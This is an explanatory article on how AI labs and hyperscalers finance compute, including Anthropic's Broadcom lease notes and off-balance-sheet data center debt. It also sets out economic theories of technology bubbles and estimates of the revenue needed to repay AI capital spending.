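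Anthropic has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips. Broadcom has agreed to accept notes, which are promises to pay later, for up to $42 billion of the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the rate is 9% a year, rising to 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent would grow to $1.56 billion at the 9% rate if Anthropic left it unpaid for five years.

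### The case for the deals

Companies have long financed their own customers. General Motors set up a lending business in 1919 so that people could buy its cars on credit, and buyers repaid the loans from wages that didn't depend on General Motors. In the late 1990s, makers of telephone equipment lent heavily to new phone companies, which could repay only if they found enough subscribers. Many of those companies went bankrupt, and the equipment makers lost billions.

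Anthropic looks more like the car buyers than it did a year ago. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 1.75 times its compute bill. Most of that revenue came from businesses that don't supply it, although three of its suppliers, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, buy Claude for their own use. OpenAI still spends at least twice what it earns, so it depends on investors, including suppliers, to cover the difference.

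The deals also secure capacity that a lab might not be able to buy later, since data centers take years to build. When Anthropic (2026) announced its deal with Google and Broadcom, it said its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that it needed the capacity to keep up with that growth. It still ran short of compute that summer and paid much higher prices to get more at short notice. So far, then, Anthropic would have lost more by ordering too little compute than by ordering too much.

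However, the suppliers' financing may not last through a downturn. Google can defer some of its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which is when the lab would need it most. Amazon releases its money in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones, which gives the lab a reason to keep expanding.

### From profits to borrowing

Until 2025 the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centers out of profits. They have since borrowed much more, partly by selling bonds. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. The same month, it arranged for a separate company to borrow about $27 billion for a data center in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own most of that company. The company owes the debt and Meta rents the site, so the debt isn't on Meta's balance sheet. Meta can leave after four years, but it has promised to compensate the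 investors if the site is then worth less than an agreed amount.

Much of this lending is private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies. These loans seldom trade, so outsiders can't watch their price for signs of trouble. Some borrowers pledge their chips as security. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents Nvidia chips to labs, borrowed $2.3 billion this way in 2023. Chips are worse security than a building because better chips can make them obsolete within a few years, and a lender selling them after a default would probably be doing so when other companies were selling theirs too. Lenders therefore want fast repayment or a promise from a financially stronger company to cover losses.

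Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to a building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $35 billion of the debt is for Google's chips, and Broadcom has agreed to support much of that portion under certain conditions if Anthropic stops paying. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan in which a special-purpose company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged for this company to borrow about $31 billion in senior notes and $4.5 billion in junior notes. Holders of junior notes normally take the first losses, and Broadcom's support protects the senior lenders.

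Anthropic itself has only $6.2 billion of debt, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). That matches the amount of the old interest-free loans that Amazon still holds. The $6.2 billion excludes the far larger sums that others have borrowed because Anthropic promised to pay rent.

Published accounts don't always reveal these connections. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 financial or supply relationships, only four of which were named in both sides' documents. Anthropic's prospectus omitted the cloud company Akamai, even though Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differed by $15.7 billion. Companies can honestly value an asset differently when it has no market price, but a gap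 that large makes it hard to work out who would lose how much.

In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), thought an AI bust was unlikely to cause a wider financial crisis because debt had paid for little of the boom, so shareholders would take most of the losses. That argument has weakened as borrowing has grown. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one market was now more likely to spread to others. It also found that AI investment had supported global growth, that recent market swings had spread little, and that the UK financial system had coped well. It didn't predict a crash.

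### How a growth forecast becomes a bill

Suppose a lab with $10 billion of annual revenue expects to triple it within a year and signs contracts for $15 billion of compute. If the forecast is right, it has $15 billion left for salaries and other costs. If revenue grows by only 50%, which is still unusually fast for a company of that size, all of it goes to compute suppliers and the lab has to raise more money to pay its staff.

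Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic has to order compute years before it knows how much revenue the compute will bring in. According to EconoTimes, he said Anthropic plans around a pessimistic scenario that it expects to beat about nine times in ten. This rule is sensible, but it protects the company only if its forecasts are sound, and outsiders can't check them.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It expects the total to reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, so payments would average about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months. Anthropic has promised to pay whether or not AI companies can earn enough to justify such spending. In a passage that Kahn quotes, it tells investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

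Before the IPO, Ortutay expected Anthropic to run through its cash quickly unless it raised more. After the share sales, it has roughly $250 billion, enough to pay these bills for about two and a half years if it had no revenue and no other costs. Kahn reports that Anthropic has also been offering customers lower prices in return for multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, which passes some of the risk on to them.

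These contracts make it more expensive for a lab to hold back a model for safety reasons. Anthropic's compute bill for the coming year averages about $5.9 billion a month, and it doesn't fall if a release is delayed. A delay wouldn't waste all of that compute, since Anthropic could use the chips to run older models or the safety tests. But Anthropic mostly can't cut its costs while it waits for new revenue, as a lab that rented compute by the day could.

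## Theories of how a real technology can be overpriced

Labs can pay bills like these only as long as investors value the labs very highly. Those valuations could be too high even if AI proves as useful as its makers hope. Economists explain this in several ways and disagree about whether it requires anyone to make a mistake.

### Fundamental value plus a bubble

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) starts from the standard formula P = F + B, where P is the price of a share, F is its fundamental value, and B is the bubble. B pays no dividends, so investors gain from it only if it grows. To keep holding the share, they must expect B to grow at the rate of return they require.

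Suppose a share costs $100, of which $20 is bubble, and investors require 10% a year. They must expect the bubble to be worth $22 in a year. If they think it has a one-in-five chance of bursting during the year, a surviving bubble has to reach $27.50, because four-fifths of $27.50 is $22. After five years without a crash, it would be about $98. The bubble has to grow faster when investors think a crash is more likely.

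Such a bubble can't have a known end date. Nobody would overpay for the asset on the last day, so nobody would overpay the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day back to the present.

This arithmetic applies to a "rational" bubble, in which buyers judge the odds correctly. If the price is high because buyers overestimate future profits, the excess doesn't have to grow. It may shrink slowly as buyers correct their estimates, or disappear within a week.

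Theorists long thought rational bubbles were nearly impossible in shares whose dividends make up a meaningful part of the economy's income. *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (Hirano, Kishi and Toda, 2025) argues that models of steady growth rule out such bubbles by assuming that share prices and dividends grow at the same rate. In the paper's simplest model, young people save a fixed part of their income by buying shares from the old, so share prices grow in line with incomes. If incomes grow by 6% a year while a new technology spreads and dividends grow by only 2%, prices double relative to dividends every 18 years. Everyone in the model knows that the bubble will burst when the technology matures and the growth rates converge, but not when that will happen.

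In a fuller version, companies spend some of the money from overpriced share sales on research, and the knowledge stays useful after the crash. Investors in that version mind risk much less than they do in most finance models, which is a good reason not to read it as a description of today's market. But it shows that a bubble can form in the shares of productive companies without anyone being fooled.

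### When pessimists can't bet against a company

An investor who thinks a listed company is overpriced can sell its shares short by borrowing shares and selling them, in the hope of buying them back for less. If short selling is impossible, pessimists can only decline to buy, and the most optimistic buyers set the price.

Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, showed that when investors disagree about a share's future dividends, its price can exceed what even the optimists think it is worth. In their example, a share pays either $1 or nothing each year, and two groups of investors disagree about the chance of a dividend. After a year without a dividend, group A puts the chance of one next year at one in two, and group B puts it at one in three. After a year with a dividend, group A puts the chance at one in three, and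 group B puts it at three in four. Both groups value a dollar received a year from now at 75 cents today.

| | Worth to group A if held forever | Worth to group B if held forever | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a year without a dividend | $1.33 | $1.45 | $1.85 |
| After a year with a dividend | $1.22 | $1.91 | $2.08 |

After a year without a dividend, group A buys the share for $1.85 because it expects to sell to group B as soon as a dividend arrives. Group B then pays $2.08, partly because it can sell back to group A after the next year without one. Each group thinks it is taking advantage of the other's mistake. Harrison and Kreps denied that a share has any objective value apart from what investors believe, so they didn't conclude that the share was mispriced. But the right to resell adds at least 9% to the most anyone would pay to keep the share, and 27% after a year without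 a dividend.

*Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003) offers a possible explanation for such disagreement. In its model, everyone sees the same information, but each group trusts one source too much, so the groups take turns being the more optimistic. The bubble grows with overconfidence and with uncertainty about the business. In a 2002 draft, Scheinkman and Xiong estimated that a tax of just over 1% on each trade would shrink the bubble by only about a tenth, because owners would trade less often but make more on each sale.

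The theory applies especially to private companies. Someone who thinks OpenAI is worth half its latest valuation has no practical way to sell its shares short. Shorting a supplier such as Oracle is a poor substitute, since Oracle's shares also depend on its many other customers. Suppose 100 funds consider buying a stake in a lab, and on average they think the lab is worth $400 billion. If the ten most optimistic funds think it is worth $900 billion and have enough money between them to buy the stake, the lab can sell at a $900 billion valuation, and the other 90 funds' estimates don't affect the price.

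However, Harrison and Kreps assumed that each group of investors has unlimited money. Real optimists have limited money, so the more a lab wants to raise, the more it has to rely on less optimistic investors. The cut in OpenAI's proposed valuation in the autumn of 2026 suggests that reluctant investors can hold down a private price when the sum is large enough. Private shares are also hard to resell, so buyers have less reason to pay extra for the chance of a resale until an IPO is expected soon.

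An IPO doesn't immediately make it easy for pessimists to bet against a company, because insiders usually promise not to sell for some months, which leaves few shares to buy or borrow. Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong found in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* that a bubble in such a market is larger when fewer shares can trade, and that prices drop when the restrictions end. Anthropic's offering covered only about 6% of its shares, counting those it has promised to staff and others. If disagreement among investors has inflated the share price, the price should fall as more shares reach the market, even if the company's prospects haven't changed.

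### Success as a reason for prices to fall

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) tries to explain technology booms and crashes without assuming that investors make mistakes. In its model, a few small companies start using a new technology, and nobody knows how productive it will be. That uncertainty makes their shares more valuable because growth compounds. If a company's profits are certain to grow by 10% a year, they will be 2.6 times as high after ten years. If they are equally likely to grow by 0% or 20% a year for the whole ten years, they will be either unchanged or 6.2 times as high, which averages 3.6 times. The average growth rate is 10% in both cases, but expected profits after ten years are 39% higher when growth is uncertain.

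This uncertainty poses little risk to investors while the technology is small. If the technology disappoints, they lose money on one small holding and the rest of the economy continues as before.

If the early results are good, investors expect higher profits, which pushes the shares up. They also think the rest of the economy is more likely to adopt the technology, and once it does, everybody's income will depend on how well it works. Owning a variety of shares would then no longer offer much protection, because a disappointment would hurt nearly all of them at once. Investors therefore demand a higher return for holding the shares, which lowers what the same future profits are worth today.

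In the model, prices rise at first because the expectation of higher profits outweighs the higher return that investors require. As widespread adoption approaches, the required return has the larger effect, and prices fall even though the technology is succeeding.

Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of such an economy, and the technology caught on in about 2% of them. In those histories, the new companies' share prices rose steeply relative to the value of their assets, then declined on average for five years. Investors in the model never expect prices to fall, and they earn a fair return across all 50,000 histories. The pattern looks like a bubble partly because people who study technological revolutions pick out the 2% in hindsight.

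*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) casts doubt on the second half of this story, the fall in prices. Gutierrez and Ready reran Pástor and Veronesi's model with the original computer code and found that the fall depends on the economy deciding whether to adopt the technology on a single date fixed in advance. Just before that date, a little good news can change the outlook from no adoption to immediate adoption, so the economy-wide risk arrives all at once. When companies can adopt at any time, the risk builds gradually and, with the original settings, share prices keep rising. Pástor and Veronesi had checked this more realistic version but reported only the ratio of share prices to company assets, which falls even while prices rise because the assets grow faster.

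Gutierrez and Ready also looked at profits. If a technology's success brings share prices down, prices should fall while profits are still improving. But when internet shares crashed in 2000, the companies' profitability was falling sharply too. The share prices and profitability of listed AI companies rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. Gutierrez and Ready concede that the model can still produce a crash under extreme settings, but the evidence favors their view. Uncertainty is still a good reason for a high price, and a future crash in AI shares would more likely come from disappointing profits than from success.

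### How an overvaluation could leave the economy richer

The models so far concern whether a price matches future profits. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, points out that the price can also change those profits. When investors value data centers highly, companies build more of them, which changes the economy that later determines what data centers are worth. The July 2026 version of the model works as follows.

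AI capital, such as a data center running trained models, does tasks that workers used to do. Ordinarily, as a company adds machines, each is worth less than the one before because there are only so many workers to use them. AI capital also supplies labor, so for a while companies can add both machines and AI labor without lowering the return on each. Eventually they run short of electricity, data or the ability to reorganize their work, and returns start to fall.

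The income from AI labor goes to the owners of capital, and Caballero assumes that owners save more of their income as they get richer. As their wealth grows, they accept lower returns. In the long run, the return they require is ρ ÷ (1 + θW), where W is their wealth, ρ is the return they would require if they had no wealth, and θ measures how strongly they want to accumulate it. If ρ is 7%, the required return falls to 3.5% when θW reaches 1.

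These two assumptions can give the economy two stable states. Suppose AI capital pays 9% a year and loses 5% a year to wear and obsolescence, leaving 4%. Owners who require 6% won't keep replacing it, so the economy stays with little capital. If the same owners were rich enough to require only 3%, they would build more until returns fell, and the economy would settle with a lot of capital. The threshold between the two states is the amount of capital at which owners require exactly 4%.

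The economy doesn't cross this threshold when investors price capital correctly. Caballero shows that any higher starting price would eventually reduce owners' consumption to zero or require values that the capital could never justify. To cross it, the economy needs a period in which investors are too optimistic.

Suppose owners wrongly believe that AI capital earns an extra 4 percentage points a year. They bid up its price, and companies build more of it. As the extra return fails to appear, belief fades along the path x₀ ÷ (1 + h₀t), where x₀ is the initial belief, t is the time in years and h₀ measures how quickly owners learn. If h₀ is 0.5, belief drops from 4 points to 2 after two years. But construction has also made the owners wealthier and more willing to accept a low return, so they need less optimism to keep investing. If they now need only 1.5 points, the boom continues and can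 still reach the threshold, but if they need 2.2, it ends, the price falls abruptly and the economy gradually returns to where it began.

If the boom does cross the threshold, the price still falls eventually, but the larger stock of capital stays. It stays only because owners now find it worthwhile to replace data centers and chips as they wear out.

The result depends heavily on owners saving more as they get richer. If they don't, θ is zero and the economy normally has only one stable state, so an overvaluation has no permanent effect. The result also requires that AI can take over enough work before returns decline. Caballero chose the numbers behind the paper's charts for illustration and didn't estimate them from data, so the model can't show how close the real economy is to a threshold, or whether there is one.

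Owners of capital bear the losses in this model. They consume less during the boom to pay for construction, earn less than they expected, and then see prices fall. Workers get a smaller share of income in a successful boom, but their wages rise. If the boom fails, their wages never drop below the starting level.

Workers are protected in the model because it leaves out most of what makes real crashes painful. In the model, workers own no shares, everyone who wants a job has one, and nobody borrows. Real workers have pensions invested in shares, and lenders have put tens of billions of dollars into data centers and chips. Caballero makes a good case that an AI bubble could do lasting good, but the model gives much weaker support for the idea that only the rich would bear the losses.

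### A small chance of an enormous payoff

An investor can't use any of these models to work out what a particular lab is worth. People often justify a high price by multiplying a huge payoff by a modest probability. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of being worth $30 trillion in ten years, roughly the annual GDP of the United States, and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value in ten years is $3 trillion. To an investor who requires a 12% annual return, that is worth $3 trillion ÷ 1.12¹⁰ today, or about $0.97 trillion. If the chance is 5%, the lab is worth half as much.

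| Chance of reaching $30 trillion | Value today at 8% a year | At 12% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.28 trillion | $0.19 trillion | $0.15 trillion |
| 5% | $0.69 trillion | $0.48 trillion | $0.37 trillion |
| 10% | $1.39 trillion | $0.97 trillion | $0.74 trillion |
| 20% | $2.78 trillion | $1.93 trillion | $1.48 trillion |

The result for a 10% chance at 12% happens to match Anthropic's valuation in May 2026 almost exactly. On the same assumptions, the IPO price in November implied a chance of about 15.5%. The first-day fall of roughly $350 billion corresponds to investors lowering their estimate by less than four percentage points. Few people could say whether the true chance is 12% or 16%, so swings of this size need no other explanation.

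Such a price is hard to prove wrong, even after the outcome is known. Suppose an observer thinks a lab's true chance of success is equally likely to be 5% or 10%, and after ten years the lab fails. Failure was very likely in both cases, so the observer should lower the probability of the 10% figure only from 50% to about 49%. The outcomes of twenty similar labs would give more information, but there aren't twenty, and the fortunes of those that exist are closely linked.

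The size of the payoff is easier to check than its probability. A $30 trillion company valued at 20 times annual profit would have to make $1.5 trillion a year in profit, about 22 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If investors require a 12% annual return, OpenAI's proposed valuation of $1.25 trillion implies about a 13% chance of reaching $30 trillion. If only one lab can become that large, the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic together imply a 28% chance that it will be one of them. That seems high for a $30 trillion outcome, but not absurd.

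For a lab valued this way, each percentage point of probability is worth about $97 billion, more than Anthropic raised in its IPO. Shareholders could lose that much if a safety delay or an accident made investors one percentage point less confident.

### Why a bubble is hard to prove

A measure of the gap between price and fundamental value is only as reliable as the estimate of fundamental value. Suppose the market values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. To an analyst who assumes a 5% chance of the $30 trillion payoff, the shares seem priced at three times their fundamental value, while an analyst who assumes 15.5% finds no bubble. Wang and Chen, following the economist Eugene Fama, call this a joint-test problem because any test for a bubble also tests the assumed model of fair value. A positive result may mean only that the model is wrong.

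Statistical tests can also mistake the effects of a real technology for a bubble. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated prices that contained no bubble, only a new technology that temporarily raised profits. A widely used test gave a false alarm in 93% to 100% of cases, when the rate should have been 5%.

Wang and Chen suggest looking for several warning signs in the same place, such as a gap between price and estimated value that keeps widening while sales stay weak. They also recommend judging each part of the AI industry separately, as they did in May 2026.

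| Part of the industry | What supports its value | How it could be overpriced |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large sales and high margins while chips are scarce | Investors assume the shortage will last; a few customers buy most of the output |
| Cloud companies | Established customers and strong finances | They build to keep up with rivals and earn little on the new capacity |
| Data centers and power | Growing demand and limited electricity supply | Owners borrow for longer than the equipment stays useful |
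| Frontier labs | Fast-growing use of their models | Computing costs stay high while rival models become interchangeable |
| Applications | Software built into customers' daily work | Customers can easily switch to a similar product |
| AI agents, which carry out whole tasks | They could take over complete jobs | Errors, security failures and legal liability slow their use |
| Startups | A few may grow enormously | Investors compete to buy in before there are any sales |

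They concluded that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places, most likely among highly valued private labs, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data center projects. They thought the valuations of the largest chip and cloud companies were better supported because those companies already had real revenue.

Assessing each part of the industry separately is more useful than giving a single verdict on "AI", but the paper relies on judgment and doesn't estimate how overpriced any part is. Some of it is also out of date. It complained that outsiders couldn't see the private labs' terms and costs, and Anthropic has since published its accounts.

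The parts of the industry are linked. If investors have overpriced the labs, they have probably overestimated future chip sales too, so a chipmaker with excellent accounts could still lose much of its value.

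## Calculations of the revenue needed to repay the investment

Most arguments about an AI bubble use a simpler calculation instead of these models. Analysts add up what companies spend on chips and data centers, work out how much customers would have to pay for AI to cover that spending, and compare the result with what customers pay now. Published estimates of the required revenue range from about $300 billion a year to $6 trillion, largely because analysts include different amounts of spending and make different assumptions about costs.

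### What the largest companies spend

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the capital expenditure of the five companies that build most AI data centers.

| $ billion | Total | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 |
| 2023 | 150 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 |
| 2024 | 226 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 |
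| 2025 | 381 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 |

The totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The 2026 figure is about 2.4% of US GDP, compared with a peak of roughly 1.5% for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s. The comparison is rough because the five companies also build outside the United States.

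The companies have raised their spending plans since Wachter and Wachter wrote in June. By the end of October, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), compared with $690 billion for the same four in the table. Oracle expects to spend $90–95 billion in the year to May 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Oracle Q1 Results*).

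None of the four has given a figure for 2027, but analysts on average expect them to spend $1.04 trillion together, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Higher forecasts mostly cover more companies. The research firm TrendForce expects nine companies, four of them Chinese, to spend over $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies thinks spending may instead peak in 2026, or at least pause. The four American companies have less room to increase spending than they did. Fitzgerald calculates that they had $62 billion of cash left after capital expenditure in the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

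### What $1 trillion of equipment has to earn

Suppose a company spends $1 trillion on equipment that lasts five years, and its investors require a 10% annual return. It needs the same payment A each year, such that

A ÷ 1.1 + A ÷ 1.1² + A ÷ 1.1³ + A ÷ 1.1⁴ + A ÷ 1.1⁵ = $1 trillion.

The company needs about $264 billion in revenue a year to repay the investment. If the equipment lasts only three years, the company needs about $402 billion a year because it has to recover its money faster.

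Customers must pay more than that, because some of their money goes on electricity, staff and other running costs. If these take half of revenue, the company needs revenue of $528 billion a year when equipment lasts five years, or $804 billion when it lasts three. The next table starts from the $528 billion case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Revenue needed each year |
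|---|---|---|
| Return investors require | 5% to 15% | $462 billion to $597 billion |
| Life of the equipment | Six years to three | $459 billion to $804 billion |
| Share of revenue spent on running costs | 25% to 75% | $352 billion to $1,055 billion |

Running costs change the answer most but get the least attention in public arguments. Allowing half of revenue for them may even be too little if we count every company between the customer and the chip. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about 58% of its revenue on compute. Its suppliers had to pay for electricity and staff out of that before they could recover the cost of the equipment.

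If companies spend $1 trillion on equipment every year instead of once, a shorter equipment life doesn't increase the total revenue they need, but each chip has to bring in more. With five-year equipment, they eventually have five years' purchases in use, each needing $264 billion a year, for a total of $1.32 trillion a year. With three-year equipment, they have three years' purchases in use, each needing $402 billion a year, for a total of $1.21 trillion. They have to earn that with $3 trillion of working equipment instead of $5 trillion, so each chip has to bring in about 50% more.

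### How long a chip keeps earning

Calculations that assume everything lasts only as long as the chips somewhat overstate the revenue needed, because data centers are expected to last longer. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years and its data centers to last between seven and 40. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and data centers made up the rest. If 65% of a $1 trillion investment lasts six years and the other 35% lasts 25, the owner needs only about $188 billion a year before running costs. If the servers last three years, the owner needs $300 billion a year.

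It is harder to say whether six years is realistic. Cloud companies used to assume that servers lasted four years and later extended this to five or six, which reduced the depreciation they report each year. Amazon then shortened its estimate, according to *AI Capex Arms Race*. Wachter and Wachter assume servers last four years.

A chip can become worthless long before it breaks, because its owner should switch it off once customers will pay less for its work than the owner pays for its electricity. The owner may replace it even sooner if the data center has a fixed supply of power, since a newer chip could do several times as much work with the same electricity.

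So far, old chips have held their value well. In September 2026 Oracle told analysts that every AI chip whose rental contract had ended that quarter had found a customer at 20% above the original price, and that most of those chips were at least four years old. *甲骨文电话会*, by 龙, reports that Oracle had 97.9% of its chips in use. This is good evidence that chips can last longer than three years, but customers were paying those prices during a shortage. If companies build too much, old chips will probably lose customers first because they use more power for the same work, so the estimates of chip life and demand are likely to prove too high at the same time.

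Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* warns that if companies spread the cost of chips over too many years, their AI services look cheaper to provide than they are. It argues that this gives the large companies three to six years to sign up customers, who then find it expensive to leave once the full cost appears. Oracle's renewals suggest that accountants haven't yet overestimated how long chips last.

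### Estimates for the whole industry

In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026), the economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings estimate that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in AI revenue. To justify this spending, the six companies would need between $2.4 trillion and $3.8 trillion in AI revenue over the next six years. The lower figure would let them break even after paying investors a normal return, and the higher one would match the return they earn on their existing businesses.

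Bernstein and Cummings then add forecast spending, which brings the total for 2026–2030 to $5.7 trillion. To justify this spending, the companies would need $13.1–18.7 trillion of extra revenue from AI over ten years, on top of their existing sales. That is $2.30 to $3.30 for each dollar spent. The $528 billion example above gives $2.64 per dollar over five years, so their result doesn't depend on unusual assumptions.

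Other analysts get similar results. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) reports a comparison by Callum Williams of *The Economist*, who collected independent estimates ranging from $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year of extra AI revenue by 2030, five to six times what companies earn from AI now. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who assumes spending of about $1 trillion a year and running costs of half of revenue gets $2.4–2.6 trillion.

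Some well-known estimates fall outside this range:

- David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia estimates that the roughly $750 billion of spending in 2026 requires $1.5 trillion from final customers over the equipment's life, according to interest.co.nz.
- J.P. Morgan expected $5 trillion of investment over five years and put the revenue needed at $650 billion a year, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026).
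- Goldman Sachs expects five companies to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027 but thinks they need only about $300 billion a year to break even, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026).

Cahn's estimate doubles the spending, which allows half of revenue for other costs and nothing for investors' return. Storm (2025) notes in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* that the J.P. Morgan figure is for revenue that continues forever. At a 10% return, $650 billion a year forever is worth $6.5 trillion today. That would repay $5 trillion spent once but leave far too little to replace the chips every few years. Goldman's $300 billion is close to enough to repay the 2027 spending over five years, before running costs, but it wouldn't also repay the spending of the years before and after.

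The analysts also count different things as AI revenue.

| Estimate | Revenue needed | What counts as AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and Cummings, September 2026 | $13.1–18.7 trillion over ten years | Six companies' extra sales from AI |
| Williams's comparison, October 2026 | $2.4–3.0 trillion a year by 2030 | Extra AI sales, with present sales measured on the broadest assumptions |
| Cahn, 2026 | $1.5 trillion over the equipment's life | Payments by final customers |
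| J.P. Morgan, 2025 | $650 billion a year indefinitely | Sales of the whole AI industry |
| Goldman Sachs, September 2026 | About $300 billion a year | The spending companies' AI sales |

Present revenue is also hard to estimate. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely quoted figures for 2025. The lowest, $37 billion, is what US businesses spent on generative AI, and the highest, $1.478 trillion, is Gartner's forecast of all AI spending worldwide. The large cloud companies don't report their AI revenue separately, as Zitron complains in *The AI Demand Bubble*, so outsiders have to estimate it.

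Analysts can also count the same money twice. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic passes $58 to Google for compute, the two companies together report $158 of revenue, but only $100 came from a final customer. Circular financing inflates the total further. Cahn avoids both problems by counting only final customers.

How difficult the target looks depends on the starting point. "Five to six times" implies that AI brings in about $500 billion a year now, which would have to grow by 50–57% a year to reach the target by 2030. That is fast but not unheard of. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48% in the third quarter of 2026 and that Google's more than doubled. But Bernstein and Cummings' September figures imply only about $180 billion this year for their six companies, and revenue would have to roughly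 double every year to reach the target from there.

AI sales alone can understate or overstate the revenue available to repay the investment. If AI improves Meta's advertising, Meta earns more from ads without selling any AI. AI can also reduce a company's existing revenue. Google's search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first, and Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day amid fears that AI was replacing search. If Google sells $10 billion of AI services and loses $4 billion of search revenue because of AI, only $6 billion is available to repay the investment.

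Bernstein and Cummings believe that AI will eventually be profitable. Cummings expects "trillions of dollars of profits", but not soon enough to repay the investment. They point out that electricity supplied only 5% of mechanical power in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80%, partly because factories had to reorganize to benefit from it. A company that buys chips with a life of five or six years can't wait that long. This is the strongest part of their case, although the comparison is probably too pessimistic, since customers can use AI on computers they already own.

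The calculations are less convincing when they treat all the forecast spending as something AI must repay. If sales disappoint in 2027, a company can build less in 2028 and will then need less revenue. How much it can cut depends on how much spending it has already committed to. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, so a large part of the forecast spending may already be fixed.

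Estimates of the revenue needed have also risen. In September 2025, the consulting firm Bain & Company estimated in *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) that the industry would need $2 trillion a year by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short. A year later, Bain put the requirement at $6 trillion a year by 2031, according to *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year* (Udinmwen, 2026). AI revenue grew quickly during that year, but planned spending also grew, so strong sales alone didn't bring the industry closer to repaying its investment.

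### Working backward from the spending

Wachter and Wachter instead assume that the companies are investing sensibly and work out how much more productive AI must have become to make the spending worthwhile.

In the model, a company buys equipment until the last dollar spent earns only the return its investors require. If the technology becomes twice as productive, the company eventually wants twice as much equipment. An observer can therefore infer from the growth in equipment how much productivity growth managers expect.

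They treat the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022 as just enough to replace worn-out equipment. If a quarter wears out each year, the companies owned about $620 billion of it. From 2024 through 2027 they spend $2,452 billion, counting the forecasts. Suppose they use that money to expand their equipment to m times its old amount in the first year, and then to replace a quarter of it in each of the next three. Then

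$620 billion × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m) = $2,452 billion.

The 0.25 is the replacement of what wears out in the first year, m − 1 is the expansion, and 0.75m is three years of replacements. The solution is m ≈ 2.7, so AI must have become about 2.7 times as productive for the companies to break even. The result doesn't depend much on how long chips last. If they last three years, m rises to about 3.0.

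A single jump of that size would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, even with no further breakthroughs. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated AI's effects from the tasks it can do, expected it to raise productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. If he is right, the companies are building far too much, and the reverse method shows how much they have bet on a larger effect.

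The formula can't show whether there is a bubble, because it assumes there isn't one. A bubble that raised spending would also raise the formula's estimate of how much AI improves productivity. If managers had got carried away and spent twice as much over the four years, the formula would give a productivity gain of about 4.9 times, even though AI itself would be no different.

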